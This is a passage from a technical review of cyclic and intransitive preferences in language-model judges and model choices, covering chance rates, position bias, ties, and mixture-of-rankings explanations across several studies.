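Some studies instead report the share of larger sets that contain at least one cycle. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so coin flips produce 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely patterns. Only n! of these have no cycle, one for each ranking, so

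chance of at least one cycle = 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Patterns without a cycle | All patterns | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 88% |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 32,768 | 98% |

In every row, an average of 25% of the triples are cyclic. Researchers could therefore report a rate of 25% or 88% for the same coin-flipping judge, depending on whether they count cyclic triples or sets of five that contain a cycle.

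We can't calculate the share of five-option sets that contain a cycle exactly from the share of triples that are cyclic, but we can set limits. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. The ten comparisons among five options produce ten wins. The number of triples without a cycle is smallest when each option has two wins, which leaves five cyclic triples out of ten. A set of five that contains a cycle therefore has between one and five cyclic triples. If 5% of a judge's triples are cyclic, sets of five contain half a cyclic triple on average, so between 10% and 50% of the sets contain a cycle.

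*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead counts the fewest answers that would have to change for a judge's preferences to fit a ranking, with ties allowed. This measure can make inconsistency look much milder than a count of cyclic triples does. Suppose a judge orders five options consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Three triples are cyclic, but changing one answer removes all three cycles.

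### How ties change the count

If a judge can also declare ties, its pairwise judgments of three options can form 27 patterns. Of these, 13 are rankings with ties allowed, and the other 14 are intransitive. Only two of the intransitive patterns are cycles. Six contain one tie, for example when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. The remaining six contain two ties, for example when A beats B but C ties with both.

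Counting all 14 patterns raises the rate of intransitivity expected by chance. If a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely, 52% of triples and 99% of sets of five are intransitive.

Ties are common in this research because many studies ask about each pair in both orders and record a tie when the answers disagree. Under this procedure, a judge that answers at random ties on half of the pairs. About 59% of its triples are intransitive, but only 3% are cyclic.

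### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges

The most detailed study of single judges is *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took existing answers from 20 language models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, which include requests for information and coding problems. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo served as the judges. For each pair of answers, the researchers asked the judge twice in each order and averaged the probability it gave to each answer being better.

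They first compared four groups of three models, chosen by their performance on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They counted an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Their "hard" measure was the share of instructions on which the judge's three preferences were intransitive. They also repeated the count without the tie band. Exact ties are then very rare, so nearly all the remaining intransitive cases are real cycles.

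| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One strong, two similar weaker ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two similar, one much weaker | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

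GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble when all three models were about equally good. The same pattern appeared in an analysis of all 20 models.

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more non-transitive holds only if we count ties. Without ties, both judges form cycles on less than 3% of instructions, far below the 25% expected from coin flips, and GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lower rate when the models being compared are similar. This doesn't make it a good judge, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also have perfectly transitive preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that fixed biases like this one may decide GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices once the effects of position average out.

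Their "soft" measure uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single strength and converts a probability p of winning into a gap in strength, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model is right, the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The researchers predicted each preference from the other two and compared the prediction with the judge's actual probability, using a standard distance between probability distributions. The average distance was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

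This distance can be above zero even when the preferences fit a ranking. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.6. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that it prefers A to C with probability 0.69. If the actual figure is 0.9, the prediction is wrong, but the judge still ranks the options A, B, C. The soft measure therefore tests whether the Bradley–Terry model fits, and a high value doesn't establish a cycle.

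Both judges date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The effect of ties on the count applies to any judge.

### Position bias as a cause

Position bias can make a model's answers cyclic even when the model has a ranking. Suppose a model ranks three options, A, B and C, but on some pairs it picks whichever option is listed first. The table shows what a researcher would find if this happened independently on each pair.

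| Share of pairs decided by position | One random order: cyclic triples | Both orders: cyclic triples | Both orders: intransitive triples, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 9% | 0% | 22% |
| 50% | 19% | 0% | 50% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

If the researcher shows each pair once in a random order, a pair decided by position has an even chance of going against the model's ranking. If any given pair is reversed in this way with probability e, a triple is cyclic with probability e(1 − e). When position decides 20% of pairs, e is 0.1 and a triple has a 9% chance of being cyclic.

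Asking about each pair in both orders produces a tie whenever position decides the answer. This removes all the cycles, but the judgments can still be intransitive if only some pairs are tied. A model that always picks the first option ties every pair, so its judgments are transitive but contain no information about the options.

GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to this extreme. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. After averaging, many of its preferences were near 0.5, which explains why its rate was so high with the band for ties and so low without it.

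GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were also intransitive more often when they showed position bias. In the group of three similar models, all three of its preferences were the same in both answer orders on 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences were intransitive on only one of those 217, compared with 67 of the other 588. This comparison may exaggerate the role of position, because when answers are close in quality, a judge is more likely both to be swayed by their order and to be inconsistent for other reasons.

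Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause, since some intransitive preferences occur on instructions where order makes no difference. They found only one such case among 217 instructions, which is weak evidence. Their experiment with different prompts is more convincing. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before choosing, the number of instructions unaffected by order rose from 217 to 301, yet the number with intransitive preferences also rose, from 68 to 153. If position bias were the whole explanation, we would expect the second number to fall. They suggest that when answers are similar, the judge may apply criteria that produce a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. For example, it could prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity.

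Adding a checklist of points to consider to the prompt reduced the intransitive cases slightly, from 68 to 64. Letting the judge both declare ties and reason step by step raised the number to 144, and adding a checklist to that combination raised it to 193, nearly three times the original 68.

Asking about each pair in both orders made GPT-4-Turbo's rate of intransitivity 17% to 44% lower than when the researchers assigned the order at random, but slightly raised the rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This fits the table above, because swapping the order removes reversals but can leave an intransitive mixture of ties and clear preferences.

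### Averaging over instructions

The cycles on individual instructions disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. None of the 1,140 possible triples of the 20 models was cyclic.

Averaging doesn't guarantee this result. Each instruction counts like a vote, and the average preferences of a group can form a cycle even if every voter has a ranking. The result probably arose because cycles on single instructions were rare and pointed in different directions, while the models' general differences in quality pushed most preferences the same way.

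The result also depended on averaging four calls for each comparison. When the researchers used only one randomly chosen call, a cycle appeared among the 20 models. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

A leaderboard can be unstable even without a cycle. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o because it beats the baseline 72% of the time, while GPT-4o does so 68% of the time. But when the two are compared directly, each wins half the time. Using each of the 20 models as the baseline gave 20 leaderboards, and only 20% of the models held the same place in all of them. On average, two leaderboards agreed on 61% of the places.

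Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry score to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. To save money, evaluators can instead compare a new model with a few models of similar strength, which takes about five comparisons on a leaderboard of 20 models. These methods give a more stable ranking, but they can't represent a real cycle in the judge's preferences.

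### Rates for larger sets of answers

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found much higher percentages, mainly because it counted sets of four and five answers. It used questions from two chatbot benchmarks and answers from a range of models. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. A set counted as intransitive if any triple in it was.

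| Judge | Intransitive sets of four | Intransitive sets of five | Sets of five with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

GPT-4o's 24.3% is not directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of 8.45% in the AlpacaEval study, because the first figure is for sets of four and the second is for triples. A set of four contains four triples, so if 11.7% of sets are intransitive, between 2.9% and 11.7% of triples are. That range includes 8.45%, so the two judges could easily be equally consistent.

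Most of the violations involved ties, so the new method in the last column keeps more information from each comparison. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and B a 55% chance in the other, the usual rule records a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues instead add the probabilities from both orders, which gives A 135 points and B 65, so A wins.

This seems sensible, since the judge was much more confident in one of its two judgments than in the other. But part of the improvement is automatic, because breaking ties removes the most common kind of violation. GPT-4o's agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5%. That measure counts a tie as wrong whenever one answer is better, so even arbitrary tie-breaking might raise it.

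The larger Llama judges were more consistent than the smaller ones, but Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters was intransitive less often than the version with 27 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 was intransitive on 64% of sets of five, compared with 37% for the ordinary Llama model. The researchers suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

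### Cycles as a warning sign

If cycles come from unreliable judgments, questions that produce many cycles should also produce worse leaderboards. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) tested this in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* with two judges, GPT-5 and Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation. They took 80 benchmark questions, wrote four paraphrases of each, and had both judges compare the answers that 20 models gave to each version. Each judge produced 400 full sets of 190 pairwise comparisons.

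They counted loops of three and four models, treating a tie as a win in both directions and discarding loops made only of ties. For three models, this rule flags the same 14 patterns as the AlpacaEval and *TrustJudge* studies do.

Sets with more loops gave rankings further from the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The researchers then kept the half of the sets with the fewest loops in each subject and built leaderboards from samples of those. On a scale where 0 means an identical ranking and 1 a reversed one, the average distance from the human ranking fell from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5, and from 0.083 to 0.070 for Prometheus. For each judge, filtering brought the leaderboard closer to the human ranking in five of the eight subjects.

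The gain is modest, and the link between loops and errors may not be causal. A question that every model answers similarly is hard to judge consistently and also gives little evidence about which model is better. Dropping it could improve the leaderboard either by removing inconsistent judgments or by removing an uninformative question.

Huang and colleagues also warn that a consistent judge can still be wrong, since a stable preference for a certain style produces no cycles. If the judge's preferences really are cyclic, filtering hides the cycles, because the remaining judgments are closer to a ranking than the judge's preferences are.

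### More capable models

The broadest recent evidence comes from models choosing what to do, rather than judging other models' answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model read two questions, mostly from Quora, chose the one it preferred to answer, and then answered it. In another, a model chose between two work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, and began the one it chose.

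The researchers compared questions only within groups of ten, which gives 2,400 triples per model. The work tasks came in groups of nine, which gives 1,680. They randomized the order of each pair and calculated the share of triples that were cyclic.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. The trend held with six other measures, including release date, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. On the work tasks, the correlations with those six measures were weaker, between −0.41 and −0.63.

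Position bias could explain part of this. The researchers estimated each model's bias in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 76% of the time. They then removed every model with a bias of at least 200 points and recalculated the correlations.

| Experiment | Models left | Correlation | p-value | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
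| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.13 |
| Work tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.48 |

The trend holds up fairly well for the Quora questions, although the rank correlation is no longer statistically significant. For the work tasks, there is no longer clear evidence of a trend, but 13 models are too few to rule one out. In a sample this small, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.35.

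Newer and stronger models can also have strong position bias. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points on the work tasks, enough to decide about 97% of choices between equally attractive options. Models that reasoned before answering had less bias, averaging 94 points on the Quora questions and 101 on the work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that didn't. Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to order. However, its intransitive cases more than doubled when it reasoned this way, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make preferences transitive.

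### Whether a cycle caused by position is a cycle in preferences

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative than the filtered ones. In their view, the choices are incoherent whether a cycle comes from position bias or from inconsistent values.

A model whose pairwise choices form a cycle may still have transitive preferences. Suppose a model values A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1, and adds 5 to whichever option is listed first. It always picks the first option. If a researcher lists A before B, B before C, and C before A, the choices form a cycle. Reversing the order within every pair reverses the cycle. The model's values for A, B and C are transitive throughout, and the cycle reflects the order in which the researcher listed the options.

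A model is usually said to prefer the option it picks more often across both orders, and this definition gives the same answer. The model in this example picks each option half of the time, so it is indifferent between all three, and that indifference is transitive. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues leave out this kind of correction only when they count cycles. When they measure the strength of preferences, they make a similar correction by fitting one score per option plus a bonus for position.

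Their view makes more sense when the concern is how a model behaves in use. A trader who controls the order of the options could run a money pump on the model in the example by always listing the new option first. The model would swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and might pay for each swap. Similarly, a judge that sees each pair only once can add a cycle caused by position to a panel's results, whatever its underlying values.

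Researchers could avoid much of the disagreement by asking a model about every pair several times in each order and reporting cycles and ties separately. Cycles that appear under a single order show how the model may behave when nobody corrects for position. Cycles that remain after averaging both orders are better evidence of intransitive preferences, though with few repetitions some could still be due to chance.

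## Whether one model's inconsistency comes from several mixed rankings

A model may have several rankings and follow a different one from answer to answer. Its averaged choices could then form a loop for the same reason that a panel's votes can, so a loop doesn't prove that the model ever answered without a ranking. To test whether a model mixes rankings, we first need a definition of transitivity for choices that vary.

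### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. If this holds for every set of three options, the model's more frequent choices fit a ranking, possibly with ties.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter. Under the same conditions, the model must pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent. The table gives three examples.

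| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | Holds | Holds |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Fails |

The strong condition matters because the usual explanation of inconsistent choices, a single ranking plus random error, implies it. In a single-order noise model, such as the Bradley–Terry model, each option has one underlying score. For every comparison, the model adds an independent random error to each score, always from the same distribution, and picks the option with the higher total. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's lead over C is the largest of the three leads, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

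A violation of the strong condition therefore rules out this kind of noise, but it doesn't rule out a single ranking. In the second row of the table, the model could rank the options A, B, C and make more errors when it compares A with C, perhaps because those two options have little in common.

### How several rankings produce a loop

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two places each time. She always picks the place nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The student suspects that she is irrational because she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

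If A is the alumni center, B the library and C the coffee shop, her rankings on the three days are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. These are the rankings in the standard three-agent cycle, with days in place of agents. A language model that based each answer on one of these three rankings, chosen with equal probability, would produce the same cycle. Its choices would violate weak stochastic transitivity, as in the last row of the table, although every answer follows a ranking.

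A mixture of rankings can't produce just any pattern, however. Its choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This limit holds for a single ranking, where each statement counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The left side could exceed 1 only if the ranking put A above B and B above C but not A above C, which is impossible. An average over several rankings therefore can't exceed 1 either. For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so her choices are exactly at the limit.

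The inequality also implies that the three probabilities around a loop add up to at most 2, the same limit we found for majorities. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the sum is 2.4, so no mixture of rankings can explain its choices.

The second row of the table also breaks the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. Regenwetter and colleagues use these percentages for a second adviser, who can't be choosing by distance from wherever he teaches. If he were, he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%. So choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting a mixture of rankings, and the reverse is also possible. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit some mixture of rankings. With more options, they must also meet other conditions.

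A mixture of rankings also affects the rates of cyclic triples that researchers report for single judges. Suppose a model picks one of the example's three rankings at random for each answer, and a researcher asks about each pair once. The answers form a loop with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, which is higher than the 25% expected from coin flips, even though every answer follows a ranking.

### The same dispute about people

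Psychologists and economists have argued over this for decades. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported experimental evidence that people's choices can be intransitive and argued that utility theory therefore does not describe many people's preferences, even approximately. Regenwetter and colleagues list May's experiment among those in which each person compared every pair once and the researcher counted the loops. As the calculation above shows, such a loop could also come from someone who always has a ranking but changes it between questions.

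The psychologist Amos Tversky avoided this limitation in 1969 by asking eight students to compare five gambles, with 20 repetitions of each pair. Some students' more frequent choices formed loops, so he concluded that their preferences were intransitive. But a mixture of rankings can also produce such loops, and a later analysis with corrected statistics found only one of Tversky's violations significant. *Risky decision making* similarly criticizes later claims for not properly allowing for mixtures of preferences, with or without errors.

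Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture explanation on 107 sets of choices from earlier studies, including May's, each pooled across many participants. Only 12 sets fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows. Four of those did so significantly, when chance alone would produce about five at the 5% level. This is weak evidence about any one person, because pooled answers can fit a mixture just because different people have different rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues also warn that some participants' answers may not have been independent. Still, the reanalysis shows that a loop in averaged choices is poor evidence against transitivity.

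### Evidence that language models mix rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young apply the same idea to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items in four tasks, each with 50 items. They chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars.

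Each task has 1,225 pairs of items. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, sampled each version repeatedly, and labelled the options with random letters.

They first tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistency. They ordered the items by how often each one won, then measured how far each set of three fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model picks the first item over the second 70% of the time and the second over the third 80% of the time, it should pick the first over the third at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. Even a model with a single ranking would show some shortfall by chance in a finite sample, so they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a noise model fitted to the data and compared the average shortfalls in the simulated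 and real answers.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones almost everywhere. This also held within each combination of wording and order, so pooling different prompts doesn't fully explain it. The typical excess was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but 9 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

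Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings, each with its own weight and Bradley–Terry scores. For each answer, the mixture model draws one ranking according to the weights. It then chooses between the two items using either that ranking's scores or a coin flip, which allows for answers the language model picks at random.

The table gives the effective number of rankings, which takes their weights into account. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' checks for reliability.

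| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Some of the rankings are easy to interpret. When the researchers fitted the model to people's answers to the Moral Machine, the ranking with the most weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the first (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3's two main rankings resembled neither human ranking.

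On the factual tasks, the rankings seem to reflect mistakes about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third among the 50 cities. The ranking with the most weight put it 41st.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers removed a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single set of Bradley–Terry scores. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

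### Doubts about the mixture explanation

These results are strong evidence against single-order noise, but much weaker evidence that the models mix several rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture model had only one ranking, even though the first test had rejected single-order noise there too. The clearest case is OLMo 3's answers about half-lives, which had one of the largest excess shortfalls, at 7.7 percentage points. The fitted model still had only one ranking, so something else must explain the inconsistency.

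The predictions also give some reason to doubt that the extra rankings are real. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on jokes and cities to those answers needing little more than one ranking. But in their own fits, they found more than one ranking for five of the seven models on jokes, and clearly more than one for four of the seven on cities. If those extra rankings were real, we would expect them to improve the predictions more.

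The comparison also leaves out other explanations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a mixture from errors that are correlated across comparisons. Uncertainty about a single item can also look like a mixture. For example, a model might always say that New York is larger than Columbus, but put Denver above both in 40% of its answers and below both in the rest. New York then beats Columbus 100% of the time and Columbus beats Denver 60% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires New York to beat Denver 100% of the time. It does so only 60% of the time, although the model is unsure only about Denver. The model's answers can be described as a mixture of two rankings of the cities, but calling these two systems of values would be misleading.

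Prompt wording could also account for some of the rankings. Half of the prompts about jokes told the model it was a comedian. If this changes the model's taste, the fit may find two rankings even when each prompt produces only one. The researchers controlled for wording when they tested for noise, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled across wordings.

Finally, the number of rankings is uncertain. The method worked less well on simulated data with five true rankings, and two estimates in the table are close to five, the maximum the fit allowed. Chawla and colleagues also say that the rankings need independent confirmation, for example from the topics in the models' written reasoning.

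### Evidence against a mixture

Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture explanation directly and found little support for it. They asked five models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which of two acts was morally worse. Each set of choices used seven short descriptions of wrongdoing, one for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. One set includes a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers.

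There were six such groups of descriptions, from more to less severe. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and treated the two orders as separate sets, which gives 12 sets of 21 choices per model. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than sampling repeated answers.

Three tests were applied to each set of 21 choice probabilities, one for each pair of the seven acts. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires a single ranking in which the higher-ranked act in every pair is chosen with a probability of at least 50%. The second raises this threshold to 90%. The third requires that some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven acts reproduce all 21 probabilities.

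| Model | One ranking, 50% threshold | One ranking, 90% threshold | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The detailed results weaken the mixture explanation further. All 13 sets that fit a mixture also passed the first test, so a mixture explains none of the 24 sets in which the more frequent choices fit no ranking. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when a model's choices are transitive, a single ranking usually describes them.

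However, the mixture test is very strict because it allows no error beyond a small numerical tolerance. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. It follows the ranking A, B, C almost perfectly, but it fails the test because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. Llama 4 had a similar result. In one of its 12 sets, it gave at least 90% probability to the option that a single ranking placed higher in every pair, yet none of the 12 sets fit a mixture.

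Position bias also complicates the results, because each set uses only one order of presentation. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or its violations. When Grok judged the fourth group in the original order, it ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts. In the reverse order, it ranked the same act second least bad.

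Position bias could even make a set of choices look transitive. If a researcher presents every pair in the order of a single list, a model that always picks the first option appears to have a perfectly transitive ranking, which is just the order of the list.

### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, they got a ranking for four of the five models. The same four, all except Llama 4, also passed the mixture test. Gemini passed even though none of its separate sets fit a mixture.

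Averaging can produce this result when the separate sets have errors in opposite directions. For example, the model that always picks the first option produces a loop that reverses when the researcher reverses the order within every pair. Neither loop fits a mixture of rankings, but their average is an even split on every pair, which fits an equal mixture of the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A.

If every set fits a mixture of rankings, so does their average, because combining several mixtures gives another mixture. Averaging can therefore turn failures on this test into a pass, but it can't turn a collection of passes into a failure. With weak stochastic transitivity, it can do either. Wasson and colleagues give this example of two sets that each fit a ranking, while their average forms a loop:

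| | A over B | B over C | A over C | More frequent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

The three models whose averaged ranking matched none of their separate ones were Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. (The text of the study names GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2 gave its averaged ranking in both orders at the fourth severity level.)

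Wasson and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the averaged rankings an artifact. The separate rankings have something in common, since the harm to physical well-being came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that fit a ranking, and averaging over both orders is a sensible way to reduce position bias. But the averaged rankings are misleading if we read them as rankings that the models apply in each case. They also may not describe the models' views of the moral principles. In an earlier survey, people rated the physical harm as worse than the disloyalty at every severity level, so the models may have put physical harm first and disloyalty last because of the particular examples.

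A better check would average the answers from the two orders within each severity level. This would reduce the effect of position without combining answers about different acts.

### Comparing the two studies

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven smaller open-weight models | Five widely used models, none in common with the first study |
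| Options | 50 items in each of four tasks | Seven acts in each set |
| Answers | Repeated samples, after reasoning where the model does this | Probabilities of the first token, without reasoning |
| Prompts | Four wordings and both orders, pooled for the mixture fit | One wording, with each order tested separately |
| Test of the mixture | Does it predict better than one set of scores? | Does it reproduce every probability? |

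The last difference may matter most. A mixture can predict a model's choices better than a single set of scores without reproducing them exactly, so both results could be correct even for the same data.

The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Adding random errors to a single set of scores and sorting the options gives a ranking, and repeating this gives a mixture of rankings. For pairwise choices, every single-order noise model is therefore equivalent to some mixture of rankings, and so is the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted, including its coin flips. This means the 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' mixture test can't come from single-order noise, and Chawla and colleagues found the same for their models. When Wasson and colleagues say that a single ranking explains most of the transitive sets, they mean only that it predicts the more frequent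 choice on each pair.

Both groups reject what they call random utility, but they define it differently. Chawla and colleagues use the term for a model that gives each item one score plus independent noise, and they propose a mixture of rankings instead. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" to mean a mixture of rankings.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses the term in yet another sense. It shows that the standard way of sampling a token is mathematically the same as adding random noise to the model's internal score for each token and picking the highest. This is true of every reply, whatever the model prefers. It doesn't make choices consistent across prompts, because the scores for "A" and "B" can change freely when the options change. But the paper also found nearly perfect transitivity when twelve models chose between investments, each described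 by an expected return and a measure of risk. Models may be more consistent when the options are described by two numbers than when they are jokes or moral wrongs.

### What would decide between them

Chawla and colleagues could start by testing the triangle inequality on the answers they already have, using the 19,600 sets of three items in each task. If the models mix rankings, violations should be no larger than sampling error would produce. Larger violations would show that no mixture of rankings can fully account for the answers, however well it predicts them. Researchers should also run both kinds of test on the same models, options and prompts, allowing for error in the mixture test.

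Even a good fit wouldn't prove that a model switches between rankings, because different processes can produce the same pairwise choices. If a model splits evenly on every pair, it may rank the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, or it may have no ranking and answer at random. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which answers to different pairs occur together.

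Experiments on people offer one way to distinguish errors from changes in preference. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. If a person's preferences stay the same within a session, two different answers to the same question must reflect an error. Changes between sessions can then reveal changes in preference.

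A language model has no such sessions when each prompt starts a new conversation. Researchers could create one by asking for several comparisons in the same conversation, but the model might then be consistent only because it can see its earlier answers. They could instead ask the model to write down its criteria, then copy that text into a separate prompt for each pair. If the model switches between rankings and the text determines which one it uses, answers given with the same text should be transitive, and different texts should lead to different rankings. If loops are still just as common among answers given with the same text, a mixture of rankings is probably not the main cause.

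## How often aggregated panels turn out cyclic

We can't infer how often a panel's votes form a cycle from a single model's cycle rate. Published figures for combined preferences range from no cyclic triples to cycles in almost 90% of an exam's subjects. Much of this range comes from researchers counting different things. To compare two figures, we need to know who voted, on which options and by which rule, and how often random rankings would have given the same result.

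### Agents that submit rankings

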